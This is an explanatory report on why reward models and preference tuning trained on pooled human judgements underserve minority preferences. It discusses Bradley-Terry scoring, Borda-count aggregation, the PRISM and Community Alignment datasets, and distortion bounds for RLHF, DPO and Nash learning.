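# Preference coverage gaps in aligned language models: why training on average preferences underserves minority requests

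## How language models learn from pooled preferences, and what a coverage gap is

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Training on a vast body of writing gives it knowledge but does not make it a good assistant, so developers then tune it on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers pool these picks and adjust the model until it tends to give the sort of answer people picked. In *average-preference training*, the usual version, one model learns from everyone's judgements, with no record of who holds which preference. But some users want things that few or none of the people in the pool wanted. A *preference coverage gap* is the set of preferences that users may hold but that are far from every preference represented in a model's training data. The term comes from *Robust Preference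 Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers, each pair judged by four annotators. One of its questions is whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it was a matter of personal preference. The annotators disagreed about which answer was better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the disagreement to length, since only some people want the detail.

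Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and on 24% in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset with three to five annotators per pair. These figures exclude pairs where every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference. Zhang and colleagues reviewed samples of the disagreements by hand and found that length played a part in 38% of them in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers, which an annotator might miss or forgive, played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Taste therefore explains a good deal more of the disagreement than carelessness does.

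### From two answers to a tuned model

The standard procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already had its main parts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

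It starts with imitation. Contractors write good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the developers train the model to reproduce them. The result is the base model, the point from which preference tuning sets out. Next comes comparison. The base model produces two answers to the necklace question, a long one and a short one, and an annotator picks one. (For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the researchers broke each ranking up into pairs.)

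The developers then fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives every response a single score. What connects scores to choices is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other:

$$P(\text{long preferred to short}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}})\big)}$$

Here *r* is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards one as the long answer's lead grows. Fitting means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

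Suppose that 60% of the pool picks the long answer. The scores that reproduce this split differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and that difference is the only record of the disagreement. It would be the same if 40% of people always preferred short answers or if everyone preferred them 40% of the time, so it can't distinguish two camps from indecision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth.

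Real reward models can lose even more than this. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on both datasets and found that the difference between the scores of two paired responses was about as large when annotators split as when they agreed. This held whether they trained the models on every individual verdict or, as is common, only on the majority verdict.

Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT contain no record of disagreement because, to save money, only one of about 40 contractors judged each of them. Where several judged the same pair, they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To test whether the pooled scores would carry over to people outside the pool, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for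 contractors whose judgements were used in training. The small drop favours pooling, but all five groups had passed the same screening test, so it is weak evidence about people who had not.

The last step tunes the language model against the scores. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for a response, π for the probabilities that the tuned model assigns to responses, and π_base for those of the base model. The goal is to find the π that maximises

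$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the *KL penalty*: the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when they coincide. Developers include it because a reward model is reliable only for text that resembles what it was fitted on. Without the penalty, the language model can drift into odd text that happens to score well, or settle on a single high-scoring answer to everything.

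This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The tuned model's probability for each response is the base model's probability multiplied by exp(β × reward) and divided by *Z*, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that the long and the short necklace answers are the only two possible and that the base model gives them equal odds. With β = 1, the tuned model gives the long answer 60% of the time, the same as its share of the vote. With the same votes but β = 5, the long answer's reward lead of 0.41 becomes odds of about 7.6 to 1, and it appears 88% of the time. A response that the base model almost never produces stays rare unless its reward is very high. Actual training only approximates this solution, so the formula describes the direction in which the probabilities shift better than their exact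 final values.

Here β stands for *optimisation strength*, so a larger β means a weaker KL penalty and a harder push towards high scores. Halpern and colleagues use this convention, as do Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. Much of the literature uses the opposite convention. Ouyang and colleagues multiply the penalty by β, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly has exp(reward/β) in the solution. In those papers a large β holds the model close to its starting point, and a β of 0.1 corresponds to a β of 10 here.

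Many developers now skip the separate reward model by using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method by rearranging the solution above to express a response's reward as a function of how much more probable the response is under the tuned model than under the base model. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels *Z* and leaves a loss that developers can minimise directly on the recorded choices, with the same optimum as before.

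Both routes remain in use, though "preference" now has a broader meaning. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a recent model, includes DPO stages in which the preferred response may simply be the one that calls a search tool before answering. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open tuning recipe, runs RLHF with no new human judgements and takes its scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an existing open reward model. The tastes that shaped those scores pass into the new model even if nobody decides that they should.

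### The gap as a region of preferences

Identifying which preferences the data miss requires a way to measure the distance between preferences. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) provide one in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*. They score each response on several attributes and describe a user by a *preference direction*, a vector of length one whose components are the weights the user puts on each attribute. With two attributes, helpfulness and verbosity, every direction is a point on a circle. A user at (1, 0) cares only about helpfulness. A user at (0.8, −0.6) also wants help but prefers shorter answers, like the annotators who chose the 53 words. The value of a response to a user is the weighted sum of its attribute scores.

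Mao and colleagues build their definition on this circle. Let *V*_user be the set of all directions a user might hold and *V*_train the directions that appear in training. Draw a neighbourhood of radius ε around every training direction, and call the union of these neighbourhoods *N*_ε(*V*_train). The gap is whatever remains:

$$\text{Gap} = V_{\text{user}} \setminus N_\varepsilon(V_{\text{train}})$$

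A direction in this region is an *out-of-distribution preference*, one unlike those the model was trained on. The definition applies to any number of attributes and does not set a value for ε.

Wang and colleagues trained their model on directions drawn evenly from a 45° arc, running from pure helpfulness to an equal balance between helpfulness and brevity. No training direction rewarded length. If ε is 10°, the neighbourhoods cover 65° of the circle and the gap takes up the other 295°. The gap includes the half of the circle that describes people who would prefer unhelpful answers. In the other half, where helpfulness counts in an answer's favour, 115° of the 180° lie in the gap. The formula measures directions and doesn't measure how many people hold them.

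People in the gap can also have common tastes and get good answers. A user who puts clear positive weight on length falls outside the trained arc, yet annotators as a group tend to favour longer answers. Wang and colleagues left such directions out on purpose because helpfulness and verbosity scores rise together, so training for helpfulness lengthens answers anyway. Users who like long answers may therefore be served well by a model that was never trained on their preference. Mao and colleagues hold that performance on preferences in the gap can degrade unpredictably, and they propose generating answers for nearby directions and keeping the best one. Their proof that this helps assumes the drop in quality, so experiments are needed to test whether the drop occurs.

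The idea has two further limits when applied to ordinary models. First, a circle with two attributes cannot represent annotators' disagreements about formatting, technical depth, literary taste or when a model should refuse. Second, the formal definition fits average-preference training only loosely, because that training uses choices rather than directions. The 40% who chose the short necklace answer are in the data, so strictly speaking their preference is covered, even though the majority outvoted them. A better method of aggregating choices could recover their preference, but no method could recover one that nobody in the pool expressed.

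### Who counts as a minority, and what counts as being underserved

In this report, a *minority preference* is one held by few of the people whose judgements the developers collected. These people need not belong to a social minority. For example, people who like short answers may come from every ethnic group, religion and income bracket. A view that nearly everyone in some country shares can also be a minority preference, if the pool included only three people from that country.

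The two senses overlap, which Ouyang and colleagues recognized when they cautioned that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target. For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, they suggested giving more weight to labelers from that group. But research often measures one sense and discusses the other. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) counts a preference as specific to a country when it disagrees with the scores of a global reward model. The paper describes this numerical test as a convenience for measurement that does not capture authentic cultural values, and adds that national averages can hide minorities within a country.

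Being underserved also has more than one meaning. Imagine a user who wants a brief answer about the necklace.

- She asks the question plainly and gets 356 words. Her complaint is about the *default*, what the model answers when the user states no preference.
- She adds that she wants two sentences, and gets a page anyway. Now the failure is one of *steerability*, how faithfully a model follows a preference or perspective stated in the prompt.
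- She gets her two sentences, and they are vaguer or less accurate than the long answer was. The model has followed her preference at a cost in quality.

Most of the evidence on narrowing concerns defaults and cannot settle the other two cases. Dierking and colleagues insist on separating the first case from the second, since a model can favour one perspective by default and still switch fully when asked. Their example is an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. A user may be able to fix an unsuitable default by typing a few words, but a model that no longer responds to those words may need retraining.

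Quality is the hardest of the three to judge because the request itself can lower it. Wang and colleagues observe that a very short summary of *Romeo and Juliet* may not be able to score highly for helpfulness, no matter how good the model is. A lower score for a short answer is evidence of poor service only if a better short answer was possible.

### Four views

Researchers disagree about what causes coverage gaps and how serious they are. Some attribute them to the data, because a limited pool of annotators leaves out many of the people who will use the model. Others attribute them to averaging. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a single reward model serves nearly everyone suboptimally, a result it calls "preference mediocrity". A third view emphasises optimisation, which can turn a slight majority in the scores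 into an answer the model gives almost every time. A fourth view is that one shared default is acceptable, even if it is narrow, as long as users can override it.

These views are at least partly compatible. Someone may accept every formula above, agree that tuning favours the majority, and still consider the result a sensible starting point. Whether that is right depends on how large the gaps are, whether a user can close one by asking, whether quality falls unpredictably when she does, and how much serving her better would disadvantage other users.

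## The view that the preference data leave people out

A coverage gap may exist simply because nobody collected the missing preferences. On this view, developers ask too few people, from backgrounds that are too similar, and show them answers that are too much alike. The training method itself works as it should on the judgements it receives.

### Who judges

InstructGPT used about 40 contractors, and two other preference datasets also relied heavily on small groups of annotators. HH, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic with about 170,000 comparisons, had 115 annotators, 28 of whom made most of the judgements. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of similar size, had 28 annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives these counts while comparing older datasets with its own.

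A pool of 28 people would miss many less common preferences even if recruiters drew its members at random from all users. It would have a 24% chance of missing a preference held by 5% of users, and a 57% chance of missing one held by 2%. Real recruitment is far from random. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that the data often come from crowdworkers, technology workers and university students, mostly in rich Western countries.

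Developers also decide which annotators to keep. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices they face, such as whether to drop an annotator who gives too many unexpected answers, and finds that technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all. Dropping such people could remove tastes that are already rare. But some answers don't express a preference at all, so a wider pool is an improvement only if its members have real views on what they are judging. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

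To find out whose preferences a dataset contains, researchers need to know who gave each judgement. PRISM, the earlier of the two datasets that matter most here, was built to link every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then talked with chatbots on topics they chose and rated up to four models' answers to their opening message from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The British and American samples roughly match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, but the dataset as a whole still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and all of them spoke English.

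Kirk and colleagues used it to test whether the choice of judges affects everyone else. They drew 100 Americans at random, found the model that this panel rated highest, and measured how well that model would suit various groups. They repeated this with panels of only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over. The chosen models tended to suit people outside the panel's group less well. The all-white panels' choices seemed to suit the American sample as a whole better than those of representative panels did, but they suited non-white people less well, so average satisfaction can rise while a minority is served worse. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being rated highest when participants saw it beside other models.

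This experiment only chose among finished models, so it shows that panels disagree about what is good, but not that a different panel would produce a different model. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites some evidence for that from a study by Ali and colleagues, which found that annotators' demographics can change how the trained model behaves.

Answers to the survey's open question also suggest how many preferences a small pool would have to cover. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the 1,500 written answers by the values they asked for. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them. No other value appeared in much more than a quarter, and most appeared in less than a quarter. Even among people who asked for truthfulness, some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. The coding is rough, as two human coders agreed only moderately, but it suggests that nearly everyone holds some minority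 preference.

### What annotators are shown

Recruiting the right people does not help if they never see an answer they want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If the base model almost always writes secular replies, a religious annotator will compare two secular replies and pick the one she prefers, so her choice will not show whether she wanted a religious reply.

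The effect is easy to work out. Suppose that 10% of annotators hold a minority preference, that 5% of the model's sampled responses suit it, and that annotators compare two responses drawn independently. A comparison can reveal the preference only if exactly one of the two responses suits it, which happens with probability

$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

or 9.5% of the time. Since one annotator in ten belongs to the minority, a minority annotator judges such a pair in only 0.95% of all comparisons. Out of 10,000 comparisons, that makes 95.

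Recruiting more minority annotators can't do much about this on its own. Doubling their share of the pool would raise the 95 to 190, and a pool made up entirely of minority annotators would reach only 950. But if half of the sampled responses suited the minority, the original pool would produce 500. If the model never wrote a suitable response, recruiting more minority annotators would not produce any.

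### The Community Alignment study

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, set out to measure how narrow the candidate responses are. They first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples that the polling firm YouGov recruited to be nationally representative. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast, in a local language and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The researchers selected the other three by hand, two expressing opposite values and one balanced.

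For 70% of the prompts, the values came from two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. A choice scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. Averaging these scores gave each participant a position on the two scales.

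People in every country were spread widely over this plane, with a peak near the balanced point. The countries looked much alike, even though Inglehart and Welzel designed their scales to separate them. So for prompts of this kind, a dataset could include every nationality and still miss many people's preferences.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama that have since been replaced, and had GPT-4o score the answers on the two scales. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 80–91% of the time. In English, almost all of every model's answers were secular-rational and self-expressive. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

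The models' answers in English matched only 41% of human preference scores. This is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two scales. It doesn't mean that people disliked the models' answers 59% of the time. Participants picked the default Llama answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, all above the 25% expected from random choice among four answers. The main analysis leaves those picks out because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expressive values, which gave that side two of the four options. Including them shifts preferences towards self-expression, though many people in each country remain on the survival side and the traditional scale stays balanced.

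Excluding the default also leaves few choices per person. An American who saw 20 prompts would have made about 14 choices on the two scales, or roughly seven per scale if the prompts split evenly. Fewer than three per scale would remain, so some of the spread among people must be due to chance. The 41% is good evidence that models cluster where people do not, but it is a poor estimate of how many users are unhappy.

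The finding about candidate responses doesn't depend on it. Annotators usually see at most four responses, so the researchers drew sets of four from each model. They report that 60–80% of these sets contained no traditional or survival-oriented response. Their averages across models show a larger gap for traditional values, with only 15% of sets containing a traditional response and 30% containing a survival-oriented one. If the four draws were independent, a 15% chance per set would mean that about 4% of single responses were traditional, close to the 5% in the worked example.

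Raising the *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, did not reliably help. Coverage of the values did not rise steadily as the temperature went from zero to one, since a model can phrase the same outlook in many ways. Models can write answers that reflect other outlooks when prompted to, so the problem is not that they don't know about them.

The study therefore proposes *negatively-correlated sampling*, in which one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It uses a single instruction asking one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. The instruction names no particular values, yet the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%.

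To see whether this affects what a model can learn, the researchers paired the opening prompts from PRISM with three kinds of candidate answers: independent samples from one Llama model, the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one Llama model. GPT-4o acted as the annotator and always chose the answer that better expressed a given value. The researchers then tuned models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare the tuned models' answers with those of the untuned originals. The table shows how often the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B won after supervised training followed by DPO. A win rate of 50% means tuning made no difference.

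| Value the annotator preferred | One model, independent samples | 21 models (PRISM answers) | One model, negatively-correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

One model with a better instruction produced more useful candidates than 21 models sampled in the usual way. This was true even for values that models already favour, because an annotator who prefers secular answers also can't show that preference when both candidates are secular. Results varied by method. Reinforcement learning on the larger Llama 3.3 70B raised the win rate for secular-rational answers only from 49% to 55%, and putting ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt did little for traditional or survival values.

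GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the results. Zhang, Milli and colleagues reply that this is fair for their purpose, because a method that can't learn the judge's own preference has failed whether or not the judge is right about values. They concede that they have weaker evidence that their sampling method works than that the usual one fails, because they tested theirs on only two scales.

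They then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers, which PRISM rarely allows. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

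The experience of collecting Community Alignment suggests that representative sampling is difficult, although Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call it relatively straightforward compared with the other problems of RLHF. Annotators over 55 needed help by video call to use the software, 69% of the Indian annotators were men, and everyone had to know some English because the instructions were in it. The researchers ran a second wave of recruitment and selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they did not manage to balance education. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that complete coverage is economically infeasible, since even well-funded projects gather at most hundreds of thousands of judgements for billions of users.

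### Whether better data would be enough

If the preference data cause the gap, data that cover a wider range of preferences should close it without a change to the training objective. The Community Alignment experiments support part of this prediction, since they show that a model can learn a neglected preference once the candidate responses express it. But in each experiment the simulated annotator had one fixed preference and no one disagreed with it, so the experiments do not test what happens when a tenth of the annotators hold that preference.

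Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) offer another partial test in *PLURAL*. They turned answers from a values survey covering 92 countries into synthetic preference data, and used DPO to train a separate model for each of five countries. They compared each model with that country's profile in GLOBE, an independent study of cultural values. Training reduced the error in all five countries, from 15.7% in Japan to 27.7% in India. The reduction depended on what the data contained. In India, data based on real survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, while the same amount of data based on invented personas reduced it by 7.0%. Training on Community Alignment itself gave moderate gains in India and none in Brazil.

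The training objective also mattered. The five tuned models differed from each other much less than the five countries do, preserving only about 18% of the variation between countries. Supervised training on the same data preserved 30%. Some of the narrowing therefore happened after the data were collected, even though each model, like a reward model trained on a cultural subset, was tuned to only one country.

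A further problem with a single model for everyone is that a minority is outvoted even when the data represent it proportionately. In the worked example, if the other 90% of annotators actively prefer the alternative, the minority's answer wins 95 and loses 855 of the 950 comparisons that could reveal the preference. If the candidates improved until half of them suited the minority, there would be 5,000 informative comparisons, of which the minority's answer would win 500 and lose 4,500. It wins 10% of the comparisons in both cases, so its Bradley-Terry score settles about 2.2 (ln 9) below its rival's, and better data only make that estimate more certain. With an optimisation strength of β = 1, tuning would cut such answers from 5% of the model's output to about 0.6%. This is the expected result of pooled scoring, which in effect ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count.

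If the other 90% don't care and choose at random, however, their 4,500 votes split evenly, the minority's 500 all go one way, and the minority's preferred answer wins 55% of the comparisons. Better candidate answers would then be enough to shift the default towards the minority without making anyone much worse off. Some preferences may be like this, but others are openly contested. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people disagreed about whether a model should behave like a human and about safety restrictions.

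A defender of the data view can answer that scores depend on the prompt. If religious people ask different questions from everyone else, they may be the majority among those who judge answers to their own questions, and a single model could serve both groups. PRISM gives this only modest support. Background predicted topics to some extent; older people, for instance, talked more about elections and travel than younger people. But when Kirk and colleagues grouped similar prompts together, 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. In one group, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had all asked whether God exists, and the question alone gives a model no way to distinguish between them.

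## The view that averaging discards minority preferences

Suppose a developer could show every user every possible answer and record all their choices. Half of the users want a religious reply to the question of whether God exists, and half want a secular one. The data include everyone's preferences, but the reward model still has to give each reply a single score. If the religious reply scores higher, the scores are wrong for the half who want a secular one. Equal scores would be wrong for everyone, because they imply that users have no preference between the replies.

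On this view, preferences disappear when training merges the judgements, however carefully the developer chose the annotators and the candidate answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model as input. This includes the annotator's identity, her lapses of attention and the instructions she worked under. In Anthropic's HH dataset, for example, half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and half record which was more harmless, but a reward model trained on all of them has no input that distinguishes the two kinds. Because hidden context covers error as well as taste, finding it in a dataset does not prove that training lost anyone's preference.

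### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another candidate, averaged over the other candidates. The theorem covers a fixed list of candidate answers to one prompt and assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. It does not assume that any individual chooses as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

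Halpern and colleagues give a short proof and trace its central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. At the best fit, nudging any one score up or down brings no improvement. Setting the derivative of the training loss to zero gives, for every answer *y*,

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

where *z* is a randomly drawn candidate and σ is the Bradley-Terry formula. The left side is the share of comparisons that *y* wins, and the right side is the share that the fitted scores predict. Every answer faces the same pool of rivals, so the right side is the same function of *r*(*y*) for all of them, and it rises with *r*(*y*). An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

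Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of people who prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column.

| | over A | over B | over C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest reward, although most people put A first. Solving the equation above for these shares puts B's reward about 0.31 above A's and A's about 1.24 above C's. The fitted model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. No set of three scores could reproduce all the shares in the table, and the best-fitting set reverses the majority's preference between A and B.

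So averaging doesn't always favour the majority. The 40% get their first choice here because everyone else ranks it second, and A would need the support of more than two-thirds of people to overtake it. With only two answers, each one's Borda score depends only on its share of the vote, so the majority wins. Halpern and colleagues say the rule rewards broadly acceptable answers and marks down polarising ones, which critics of Borda count say favours bland options. A minority can do well under it if others find its favourite answer tolerable, but does badly if they dislike that answer, as many religious and secular users might dislike each other's.

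The outcome also depends on which answers the annotators see. B comes first if C makes up more than 20% of the sampled candidates, and A does if C makes up less, even though nobody has changed their mind and everyone considers C worse than B. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how strongly groups of respondents favoured each option, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option could change for 136. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from one set of options to another was enough to change the ranking. When a question's ranking depends on sampling, a developer who varies the candidate answers to include neglected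 views can also affect which view wins.

Many developers keep only the majority verdict on each pair, which can have the same effect. In the example, A beats both rivals by 60 to 40, so it wins every comparison in the cleaned data and comes first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer defeats.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like B least, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8, C's would rise to 1.0, and A would win with its unchanged 1.2.

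### How strongly people care

When preferences are counted as votes, a weak preference counts as much as a strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority needs that information to work out how to afford college. A chatbot trained to follow the majority leaves it out, although mentioning it would do more good overall.

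Shirali and colleagues give a similar numerical example with two answers. For 90% of users, the first answer is worth 0.5 and the second is worth 1. The other 10% also value the first at 0.5, but they find the second offensive and value it at −10. The first answer has the higher average value, 0.5 compared with −0.1, yet the second wins 56% of comparisons.

Changing how scores are fitted can't solve this in general. If people always pick the answer they prefer, a minority that finds an answer mildly annoying produces the same data as one that finds it unbearable. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also prove that if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each, then Bradley-Terry training does rank answers by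 average utility under mild conditions. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet the first condition because opinions vary far more about one answer than about the other. Giving weight to strong feelings also isn't always desirable, since Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a training method can lose. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility its model achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 3 means that for some population the model achieves only a third of the best possible average utility. Utilities run from 0 to 1. When the tuned model may move only a limited distance from the base model,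 the comparison is with the best model within that limit.

In their setting each person chooses noisily, picking answer *a* over answer *b* with probability σ(η(*u*_a − *u*_b)), where *u* is her utility and η is how sharply she chooses. (The paper writes β for η, which is unrelated to optimisation strength.) The noise helps show how strongly people feel, because someone who hardly cares picks almost at random, while someone who cares a great deal nearly always picks the same way. But σ flattens out, so strong feelings have less influence than they should.

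For example, suppose η is 4.6, so that people pick their worst option over their best 1% of the time. Suppose also that 19% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer, while the remaining 81% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. A minority user picks A over a rival 99% of the time, and a majority user picks the rival over A 61% of the time. Across the population, every pair of answers splits almost exactly 50–50, as it would if nobody had a preference, although A gives an average utility of 0.19 and every other answer gives 0.08. This happens because a minority user's preference is ten times as strong as a majority user's but shifts the pooled result only about four times as much.

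This construction gives a lower bound for every training method that has one comparison per user. The table compares it with the bounds for particular methods. *Nash learning from human feedback* is an alternative to RLHF that replaces the single score with a search for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. The linear and quadratic expressions are approximations for large η.

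| Method | No limit on distance from the base model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least η/2 | at least η/2 |
| Nash learning | η/2 | η/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least η, at most of order η² | can grow exponentially with η; no bound at all if pairs are sampled in a correlated way |

At η = 4.6, Nash learning has a distortion of 2.34 by the exact formula. For RLHF without a KL limit, the upper bound on distortion is the square of that, about 5.5.

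The exponential result comes from a case with three answers. Nearly everyone likes C best, gets a little value from A and gets none from B, while a tiny minority wants only B. Almost all the comparisons involve C, which usually wins. The minority's votes give B slightly more wins against C than A has, so B gets a higher reward than A. That would do no harm if the tuned model could produce C, but the base model hardly ever writes C and the KL limit keeps it rare. RLHF is then left to choose between A and B, and it picks B, which almost nobody wants.

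Here pooling favours a minority and disadvantages nearly everyone else. The construction also works only if annotators compare a mix of answers very different from what the base model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the base model produces the candidates, as it did for InstructGPT.

Low distortion does not protect minorities either. In the earlier example with three answers, A beats both rivals by 60 to 40, so Nash learning without a KL penalty would give A every time. RLHF would favour B, the minority's first choice. Gölz and colleagues say that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population.

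### What one model could aim for

If users want different things and one model must serve them all, the developer needs to decide what the model should maximise. Shirali and colleagues show that there are few options when the developer only has users' choices between responses. Adding 10 to every reward a person assigns changes none of her choices, so her choices reveal only the differences between her rewards. A sensible objective shouldn't depend on such added constants, because nobody can observe them.

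Suppose one type of user gives A and B rewards of 4 and 1, and another type gives them 0 and 2. A developer who wants to maximise the reward of the worse-off type would choose B, since its lower reward is 1 and A's is 0. Adding 10 to both of the second type's rewards would not change any user's choices, but the lower reward would then be 4 for A and still 1 for B, so the developer would choose A. The average reward favours A in both cases.

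Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) always gives the same ranking. The average across users is the natural choice, though they acknowledge that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. The result rules out maximising the worst-off group's reward, as the MaxMin-RLHF method aims to do, unless something other than comparisons makes rewards comparable between people.

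The average is a well-defined target, but anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to find it. Shirali and colleagues prove this for any continuous model of how people choose. They also show that knowing a little about the annotators helps. If the data link two judgements to the same person, a developer can estimate how much users differ and partly correct DPO for it. If every type of user judges every pair, a modified DPO loss converges on the right model, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. With more than three types, any direct loss that converges on the right model must discard the pairs on which they disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which takes more compute.

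Their experiment with Llama-3-8B suggests how much this matters in an easy case, where three types of simulated user differed only in whether they preferred long, short or medium-length text. Ordinary reward learning agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases, and the modified loss raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the modified loss raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. Despite the theorems, standard training found the average preference most of the time in this simple setting.

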